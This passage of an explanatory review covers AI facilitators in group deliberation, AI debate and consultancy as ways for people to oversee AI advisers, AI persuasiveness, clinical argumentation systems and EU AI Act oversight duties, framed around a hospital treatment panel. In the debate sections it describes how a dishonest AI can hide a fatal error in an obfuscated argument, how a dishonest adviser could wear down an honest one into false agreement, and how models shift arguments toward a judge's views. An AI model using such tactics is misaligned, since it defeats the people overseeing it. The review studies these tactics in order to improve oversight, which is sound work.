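Participants in the charity experiment clearly preferred to have a facilitator. When they explained why, 90 of those who preferred the summarization facilitator and 106 of those who preferred the principles facilitator mentioned inclusion, for example that it made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues also counted the messages each member sent, and participation was about as uneven with a facilitator as without one. The average variance within a group was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with summarization and 2.1 with principles, even though the principles facilitator had invited quiet members to speak 251 times. Groups also sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

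Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence for it is mixed. After each discussion, participants rated how far they had felt heard and understood. The average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator. Participants described feeling more included when they explained their preferences, but their ratings did not show this. Counting messages is also a crude measure, since a member who speaks once may still change the decision.

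The paper also reports that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions that steered the donations. But none of the survey questions it lists is about trust, and satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 in all three conditions. It is safer to conclude that people preferred a process that was changing their decisions, and that their approval did not indicate this influence.

### Why the results differ

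| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Most exceptional ratings | Best balance of positive and negative facts | None |
| Members' facts at the start | Favour three different candidates | Favour the same wrong city | Same for everyone |
| Reward | Bonus if all choose correctly | Flat payment | More influence on donations for groups that agree |
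| Facilitator writes | When it expects to help | Every 90 seconds | When it sees a need |
| Main outcome | Correct unanimous votes | Number of facts mentioned | Change in consensus |
| Effect of the AI | Large gain | Moderate gain | No significant gain |

The results are compatible because each experiment gave the facilitator a different problem. In the hiring task, members disagreed at the start and needed to combine facts under a simple rule. The facilitator's summaries counted the exceptional ratings that people had mentioned, which was most of what the task required. In the city task, members also had to give up a shared first impression and decide how much each fact mattered. In the charity task, everyone had the same information, so the facilitator had no hidden facts to draw out.

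The experiments' rewards and outcome measures also favored different things. A bonus for unanimous correct answers gives people a reason both to look for the truth and to conform. The charity groups gained influence by agreeing on anything, and most agreed without help. If Alsobay and colleagues had measured only their main outcome, the number of facts, their facilitator would have seemed successful.

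The starting positions seem the most likely reason for the gap between the hiring and city results, but the facilitators also differed. One used a newer model, decided when to intervene and had access to which attributes each member could see. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving that facilitator a task in which everyone begins with the same wrong favourite. Córdova and colleagues suggest making their task harder in this way.

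A smoother discussion does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a language model developed 53 facilitation rules from records of 432 conversations. In 462 new conversations, a facilitator that followed these rules wrote about 25% fewer messages than facilitators with hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction and anger (1.4 instead of 1.6 on a five-point scale). But no task outcome improved significantly, and 84% of groups agreed on a charity, compared with 88% before. The two sets of conversations came from separate studies, without random assignment between them or a condition with no facilitator, so the reduction in friction may have another cause. Under the rules, quick agreement also sometimes went unquestioned when the researchers' AI judge would have questioned it, which is worrying for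 a panel that needs to catch errors.

### Checks before a panel relies on a facilitator

The most direct test for steering is to run similar cases with different facilitators, and with none, and compare what the groups decide. A single panel would not have enough cases. If panels prescribed X in half of all cases without a facilitator, detecting a shift of 5.5 percentage points would take about 1,300 cases with the facilitator and as many without. This assumes the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Hospitals would have to pool their results, or a supplier would have to run the comparison on test cases before selling the system.

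Some of the test cases should give every member the same wrong starting point, such as a mistaken AI recommendation. The testers should count wrong unanimous decisions separately, because a facilitator that only makes people agree would score well when the pooled facts support the right answer. Members' private first answers would also show whether the facilitator moved them towards the evidence or towards each other's views.

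Withholding information about the options' merits from the facilitator removes one source of bias. The hospital should therefore use separate systems as adviser and facilitator on the treatment panel, and should not give the facilitator the adviser's recommendation before the clinicians discuss it. The facilitator will still have some information about real drugs, because a language model's training data will have included them. The candidates in the hiring task were invented, but the charities were real and the facilitators had their names. Even a facilitator with no information about the options' merits can give weight to a proposal by repeating it.

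Limiting what the facilitator may write would help with repetition. Liu and colleagues' rules favour questions over numerical templates that could anchor a group. The facilitator also cites the rules behind each decision to speak or stay silent, and an auditor can check these citations. A panel could also require every summary to list unanswered objections, so that the kidney test is not overlooked among the points in favour of X.

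An AI could also help before the meeting, when there is no group to steer. In a randomised experiment with 391 groups, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot before discussing a public policy. The chatbot asked what they believed, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of quality, which covers justification and respect for counterarguments, than those of groups that had watched an unrelated video. Written questions without a chatbot were less effective. The index does not measure whether a decision is correct. Still, a similar conversation could lead the pharmacist to notice, before anyone has spoken for X, that she is only assuming the AI took the kidney test into account.

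## Experiments with opposing AI advisers and a judge

Sometimes an AI adviser has more information about a question than anyone on the panel it advises. One way to supervise it is to have another AI argue against it. In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They typically assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

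If a single AI advises the treatment panel and argues for drug X, it is a consultant. In a debate, a second, equally capable AI would argue against X, and the clinicians would be the judges.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, mainly as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. They argued that defending a lie is harder than refuting one. An AI that recommends the wrong drug has to defend every step of its case, while its opponent only has to expose one false step. The opponent can narrow the dispute to one claim, then to one part of that claim, until it reaches something the judge can check, such as a kidney test that a clinician can read even though they may not be able to assess the whole case for the drug.

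Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human judges and human debaters. They found that a dishonest debater can often create an argument that contains a fatal error but gives no clue where the error is, which they call an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong, so the judge hears only an unsupported objection.

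*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem more exactly. A debater splits a question into parts and answers only one wrongly, and neither side can feasibly work out which one. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number is not prime, but no known method quickly finds its factors. Suppose a debater falsely claims that such a number is prime and splits the claim into 1,000 parts, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. The opponent knows that some part is false but cannot find it, and a judge who examines a few parts will probably see nothing wrong.

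### A protocol with a guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a protocol that deals with this problem by forbidding arguments in which a few small errors would change the conclusion.

1. An AI splits its claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the sub-claims determine the answer, for example by majority.
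2. If its opponent can show that the answer is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the AI loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the AI has to defend that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. The AI wins if the person agrees with it.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the AI says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the AI is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. One random check has about a one in four chance of finding one of these errors, and ten checks have about a 95% chance. If the AI had said that only 50 papers were sound and supported the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the result, and the opponent could object that the argument is too sensitive.

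More generally, if the limit on sensitivity is ρ (4 in this example) and there are d levels, an AI that gives a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever it tries. Its opponent does not need to know which sub-claim is false. An honest AI always wins if it can find a suitable way to split its claim. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas earlier work gave one only on average across many questions.

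The guarantee can require many debates. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate may be only one in 64, so reaching 95% could take about 190 debates, each of which may end with a question for a person. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers.

They also treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box whose yes-or-no answers are taken as true. The protocol therefore cannot correct the clinicians if they misread the kidney test.

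The limit on sensitivity creates another problem for medicine. Suppose X is suitable only if 30 safety conditions all hold. Any one false condition would change the answer, so the argument has a sensitivity of 30. Under a limit of 4, even an honest AI would lose. The panel would do better to check all 30 conditions.

### People as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy with 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played the debaters and the consultant. Participants gave an answer, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and answered again.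 The study analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate, while sceptics improved. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

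The small overall change after consultancy hides two large effects, which a calculation from the paper's detailed results brings out.

| Consultant's answer | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 61% | 37% |

People followed the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. It was right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. If people reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, their decisions would be more accurate than they were with debate, but they would still follow most of its wrong advice.

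People were less likely to abandon a correct first answer after debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. The risk was highest for people who started with a correct answer but low confidence. They abandoned it 40.7% of the time after consultancy and 11.8% after debate.

Consultancy also increased people's confidence in wrong answers more than debate did. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points with a consultant and 10 with a debate. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335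 after consultancy, which means their confidence was slightly informative after debate but misleading after consultancy.

A larger study gives similar but weaker support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between the two final scores could be due to chance, since each condition had fewer than 100 judges.

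Carro and colleagues also combined several people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident answers. This raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, probably because everyone in a group had read the same debate and had little new information to share. The treatment panel differs because only the pharmacist has seen the kidney test.

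### Models as judges, and the value of checking

A hospital might want to use another AI to judge the debate to save time. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Both models could probably answer many of the questions correctly without the debate, so it could add little and might introduce errors.

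*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of debate in which an AI proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. The critic therefore doesn't have to oppose correct advice, as an AI devil's advocate does. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of five pairs of models and made no difference with the other two.

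A critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges checked less once a critic had spoken and treated its opinion as evidence. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one critique.

If this carries over to people, the treatment panel may not need a long debate. It could ask an independent AI for one critique of the recommendation and have a clinician check each point against the patient's records. But the experiments used programming and logic problems, which are unusually easy to check, and the judges were all models.

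### Advisers that settle their own disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that debate rewards AIs for being persuasive and is too demanding for a weak judge. In their protocol, two AI advisers try to find the right answer together.

1. Each adviser answers separately. The procedure begins only if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the disputed premise, inference or sub-question behind the disagreement.
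3. Each updates its confidence in the two answers.
4. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
5. If they now agree, the discussion stops. Otherwise they repeat steps 2 to 4, up to a limit of five turns.
6. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

If one adviser recommended drug X and the other drug Z, the crux might be whether the patient's kidneys can clear X. The adviser that recommended X could then check the kidney test and switch to Z.

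Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, with two pairs of advisers. They kept only questions on which one adviser started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The judges were two weaker language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads both advisers' separate arguments | 57.0% |
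| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the advisers' answers at random would have scored 50%. Always following the stronger adviser would have beaten both methods. In a further test, the researchers balanced the questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, and always following one of them would do little better than chance. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 settings and averaged about 59%, so the discussion helped identify right answers.

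Discussion between the advisers could also make judges less accurate. On one especially hard set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64% of the time and GPT-4o 36%. Judges were right 57% of the time when they read the two models' arguments separately, but only about 38% of the time after the models had a discussion, in which Claude often gave up a right answer.

### The agreement trap

Both advisers sometimes settle on the same wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. Such errors are hard to detect from the advisers' confidence, which was usually high whether they were right or wrong. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge did not help, since GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers.

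The paper gives an approximate formula for accuracy, which in simpler notation is:

Accuracy ≈ a × T + b × q × D

T is the probability that the advisers agree on the right answer, and D is the probability that they still disagree at the end. The judge accepts an agreed answer with probability a. When the advisers disagree, the judge chooses one of their two answers with probability b, and that choice is right with probability q. When they agree on a wrong answer, the judge nearly always accepts it, so these cases add almost nothing to the judge's accuracy.

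Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in 62% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 35% and still disagree in 3%. The judge accepts 99% of the answers they agree on and, when they disagree, always picks one of their two answers. In a debate, the advisers never agree, so T is 0, D is 1 and accuracy equals q.

| Judge's chance of picking the right side (q) | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with disagreement resolution |
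|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 63.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 64.4% |

Replacing a coin toss with a perfect judge adds only 1.5 points under disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage because the protocol works even when the judge is weak. In their experiments, it helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

However, a judge who accepts almost every answer the advisers agree on provides very little human oversight, because the judge hardly ever overrides the advice. Suppose instead that the panel has only two options and examines each agreed answer, rejecting half of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Accuracy would then be 0.9 × 62% + 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 3%, or about 75%. The panel would contribute mainly by catching errors on which the advisers agree, and nobody has tested whether people would catch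 more of these than GPT-4o-mini did. The earlier experiments on panels of several AIs suggest that many people would conform to the advisers' answer.

The clinicians would have a better chance if they saw the crux before they learned which answer the advisers had settled on. They can investigate a crux such as whether this patient's kidneys can clear X. The record should also keep both advisers' first answers and show why one switched. None of this would help if both advisers had read the same incomplete notes and recommended X from the start, because the procedure would never begin.

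Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest adviser. But in a debate, an honest opponent at least keeps arguing. Under disagreement resolution, a dishonest adviser that never concedes could eventually get an honest one to concede, and the panel would then see two AIs in agreement.

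### One articulate adviser

Most panels will have a single AI adviser, and it may argue better than any of the clinicians. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to change someone's view on a British policy issue, and that person rated their view on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

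| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who could choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

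The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

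The pharmacist has one decisive fact, and she could easily lose an argument against 37 claims. The panel could therefore limit the adviser to a few short claims, each with a source, and have someone check them before the discussion continues. The clinicians' impression that the AI is honest cannot replace that check. A limit would also make good advice less persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether such a limit improves decisions. Their participants were members of the public talking about politics, and clinicians may be harder to sway on a medical question. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that decline would not protect the panel, which decides on the same day.

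An AI's persuasiveness may also depend on whether it believes what it is arguing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models about 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated each other before a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

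This somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder, but it would not protect the panel from an honest mistake. An AI that misread the notes and believes X is safe would argue for X with the same advantage. The result may also reflect the judge's own opinions, because the judge usually chose the same side of a question whichever AI argued for it, and language models may share many moral views. The higher ratings for insincere arguments are a reason not to treat clarity as a sign of sincerity.

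The experiment also suggests two precautions. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's beliefs, the model often chose to defend the judge's side instead of its own. The panel should therefore not tell the AI which drug the senior physician prefers until the AI has made its recommendation. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whichever spoke second, so a chair who wanted X could gain an advantage by letting the AI reply last. If the AI and its critic submit their arguments at the same time, neither has the advantage of replying last.

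## Prototypes, field studies and legal duties of oversight

Nearly all the experiments on AI advisers, facilitators and debaters took place under controlled conditions. In a hospital, staff have to find time for a protocol and be willing to use it. Several research groups have built argumentation systems for clinicians or patients, but no trial appears to have tested whether any of these systems improves decisions or health.

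### The Experts' Dialogue Game

In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Qurat-ul-ain Shaheen, Katarzyna Budzynska and Carles Sierra describe the Experts' Dialogue Game, which they designed for medical consultations. They modelled it on the tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on treatment for cancer patients. They first talked informally with a gynaecologist, a radiologist, a general physician and a dentist. They then searched the medical literature for communication problems in such meetings and drew 14 requirements from 14 papers. Twelve papers mentioned the transfer of knowledge between experts and 11 mentioned open discussion, but only four mentioned giving everyone's contributions equal force.

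The game replaces the usual why-question with three different requests.

| Request | When to use it | On the treatment panel |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | You accept the claim but don't see why it is true | Why does X work so well against Y? |
| Justify | You don't accept the claim | Why do you think this patient can take X? |
| Clarify | You don't understand a term or a step | What counts as poor kidney function? |

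A participant who receives one of these requests must answer it before doing anything else, and must retract any claim they cannot justify. The pharmacist would do better to ask the AI to justify X than to state her concern about the kidneys, because the others may ignore a concern. She can also send a reminder about anything still unanswered. The discussion ends only when everyone agrees to end it.

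The protocol has no move for plain disagreement, and participants may not answer a recommendation with a bare counterclaim. Shaheen and colleagues explain the second rule with an invented case in which three doctors discuss a woman with a suspected thyroid disorder. Two have agreed on a blood test. If the third asks for an explanation, the software removes the test from the list of agreed points. If the rules let her argue that the test is unnecessary instead, it would stay on the list even after the doctor who proposed it had said "okay".

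Silence counts as agreement, as under Mackenzie's rule, but here only once the discussion ends. The designers admit that an unassertive participant could end up committed to something they do not believe. This is a serious weakness on a panel with a junior physician, and the record would not show it.

### What six medical students said

The researchers built the game as a chat application with a menu of permitted replies and tested it with six final-year medical students in Barcelona. The students worked in two groups of three, without an AI. Each group had 30 minutes to agree on a diagnosis and advice for a patient with a thyroid disorder, and then took part in a group interview.

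One student liked that the software made it normal to ask for reasons, which doctors might otherwise consider rude. But three of the six found "Can you justify" too aggressive and said they would not use it in practice. Three wanted a way to agree in part. Two students thought taking turns kept the discussion orderly, while others forgot their ideas as they waited or felt pressured to speak when they had nothing to say.

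This was a formative study, meant to find design problems while they can still be fixed. A handful of users is enough for that, but such a study cannot show that the game improves decisions. No group discussed the case without the game, and the researchers did not score the diagnoses. They say that testing quality control would require qualified professionals and real use. No conflicts arose in either group, so the study also did not test the rules for resolving them.

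The first group received the patient's data in separate pieces, as in a hidden-profile task. Its members found this unnatural, so the researchers gave the whole history to one member of the second group. This may be a more realistic way to present a case, but it removes the private information that a protocol is meant to bring out.

### ProCLAIM, CONSULT and BoardroomAI

ProCLAIM is an older system for safety-critical choices. Pancho Tolchinsky and colleagues applied it to organ transplantation, where doctors at one hospital may discard an organ that a team elsewhere could use. Software agents argue about whether the organ is suitable. They use argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, each with questions for challenging it. For example, one agent might argue that a donor's lungs are unsuitable because the donor smoked for years, and another could reply that the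 donor had no sign of lung disease.

A mediator agent tells the participants which moves they can make, decides whether their arguments are valid, and settles the final recommendation. It does this using medical guidelines and past cases, according to Shaheen and colleagues' review of earlier systems. Screening arguments keeps irrelevant ones out, but it also gives the mediator more power than any chair discussed so far. If the mediator wrongly rejects an argument, the solver never receives it. A hospital would need to record each rejected argument and let a doctor overrule the mediator. ProCLAIM became part of Carrel+, an information system designed for managing transplants in Spain, but no trial seems to have tested whether it saved organs or prevented bad transplants.

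CONSULT helps patients with several illnesses manage their own treatment. It combines their health records, sensor readings, their clinician's input and treatment guidelines, which may contradict one another. A solver resolves the contradictions, and the patient can question and challenge the advice through a chat interface that fills in prepared sentences. Because the conversation is between one patient and one system, CONSULT offers little evidence about a panel. It too appears to lack an outcome trial.

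*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a prototype that lets a person intervene while several AIs discuss a decision. The prototype uses a graph that links each conclusion to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If the pharmacist marked the kidney test as out of date, the prototype would find the conclusions that depend on it and ask only the relevant AIs to revise them. The discussion cannot close until each objection has been answered, accepted as a remaining risk or deferred by a person.

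In 600 artificial tests, the program found every affected conclusion while checking about 15% of the graph. In a separate pilot with 12 invented cases, it produced a valid new decision in six. In the other six, the AIs had not received enough context, so the program declined to decide, which is safer than guessing. No people took part in the pilot, so it did not test whether they would notice what needs correcting.

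### A protocol in a company

A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap tested a structured way for people to use AI together. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 194 pairs of employees 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their department. Half the pairs could use Microsoft Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

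| | Free use | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |

The result is discouraging for anyone planning to impose a procedure on busy staff, but it is unclear how much of the gap the protocol caused. All the free-use pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

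Many pairs also failed to follow the protocol. Of the 62 protocol pairs that produced a document and described how they had worked, 23 had been unable to meet. The 22 pairs that used Copilot together as intended scored 12.5 on average, well below the free-use pairs, though these 22 may have differed from the other protocol pairs in other ways. Farach and colleagues suggest that coordination took time away from the content and that Copilot lacked the employees' knowledge of their company.

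The protocol did not require anyone to question the AI, and the experiment measured writing, not whether people detected wrong advice. Its main lesson for the treatment panel is that a hospital should check that staff have time to complete a procedure before making it compulsory.

### AI advice at a real tumour board

The closest study to the treatment panel took place at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) reports on 17 patients with head and neck cancer. The board, usually about 11 specialists, discussed each case as normal and reached a decision before it saw recommendations from two small language models that ran on an ordinary laptop. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if the AI had raised something the members had overlooked or misjudged.

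The board changed one decision out of 17, adding an examination after one model's output mentioned an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up. This is an example of how an AI can help a group that has already considered a case itself. But members marked the models' output as potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Errors included overlooking earlier radiotherapy and mistaking a diagnostic procedure for surgery to remove a tumour. The study reports no case in which the board adopted such a mistake.

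The study does not show that the board was good at resisting bad advice, because the board had committed itself before seeing the advice, the ethics rules required a specific reason for following the AI, and no comparison group saw the advice first. The researchers acknowledge that this order may have made doctors reluctant to change their minds, which could cause under-reliance. They calculate that a study would need about 240 patients to detect an improvement in the board's recommendations. More capable models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice.

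Most research on AI and tumour boards measures only how often the two agree. *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025) gives a common range of 70% to 90%. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* compares ChatGPT with a board's decisions on 100 patients and reports 76.4% agreement and a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.764. The two figures should not be identical, so the percentage may actually be the kappa. Such studies treat the board's decision as the correct answer and do not show how the board would respond to wrong advice.

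It would be useful to know how often boards change their minds after seeing an AI's advice. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reports that one board did so in about half of the cases where it had disagreed with the AI, and attributes this to a study of colon cancer. But Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025), in *Stage II colon cancer*, summarise that study as a retrospective comparison of 179 decisions with ChatGPT's output. They found 70.4% agreement and mention no second meeting of the board. The review's figure needs confirmation before it is used as evidence.

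### Fatigue and biased overrides

A board that handles AI advice well may still tire of doing so. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of the departments, the radiologists stopped using the AI's input because reconciling its findings with their own was too demanding. In an online experiment on personal finance, Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who considered themselves experts accepted less advice over time, although all of it was sound. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld its advice. A board could similarly reserve its full protocol for difficult or dangerous cases.

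*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar frustration among four groups of three people asked to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and unpleasant. They wanted to know where the AI was weak and to discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. A protocol could include that discussion, but someone would still have to choose which cases to discuss.

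Frequent overrides do not prove good oversight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice to judges, describes sentencing research by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges' departures from the algorithm's advice varied with the offender's age, employment, marital status and race. Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences. Another study in the review found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges decided alone, so a panel might behave differently, but it should at least record the reason for every override.

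### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A company can build them into the system or specify steps for the organisation that uses it, and an argumentation protocol could be one of those steps. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

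Article 14 requires that the overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations to human decision-makers.

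The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, which include biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A treatment adviser that counts as a medical device would normally fall under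 the later date.

### What an argument record can prove

An argument record would help a hospital show that it had given people the means to oversee the AI, but it would be much weaker evidence that they had used those means well.

| Duty | What the record could contain | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | The error rates that the panel received | Whether the clinicians took them into account |
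| Stay aware of automation bias | Private answers from before the advice | Why a clinician then changed their answer |
| Interpret the output | Requests for reasons, and the replies | Whether anybody checked the replies |
| Be able to override the advice | Earlier overrides and their grounds | Whether a junior physician felt free to object |

Awareness of automation bias is especially hard to document. A hospital could show a warning before every meeting and have each clinician tick a box, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. The physicians in Pakistan who received advice with planted errors had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

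Under the two-person rule, a log can be complete even when the second officer has not checked the match independently. Suppose each of two officers would confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but if the second officer simply follows the first, both will confirm 20%. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match, so the log will contain two names in either case, without showing whether the officers worked separately. Hiding the first officer's answer until the second has entered theirs would help, but a blurred photograph could still mislead both.

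To make its record more informative in the same way, the treatment panel should keep each clinician's private first answer, the time of each step, and a link to any test result that someone consulted. Manivannan's BoardroomAI adds a useful safeguard by recording a person's confirmation of a claim without counting it as evidence for that claim. If three clinicians approved X, their approval would then not strengthen the argument for X.

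These details would make a perfunctory form easier to recognise, but staff could still learn to produce them. A stronger test is to insert cases with known errors, in a simulation where no patient can be harmed, and count how many the panel catches. A hospital could then present its record with a measured rate of over-reliance.

### Green's criticism and the 2026 framework

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws of this kind work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's output and correcting its mistakes. He also argued that relying on this oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers blame the human in charge for errors that person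 had little chance of preventing.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification and evidence. On this view, a hospital would first have to show that its AI adviser was suitable for the task and that panels using the argumentation protocol caught the adviser's errors. It could not defend an unsafe adviser by adding a protocol.

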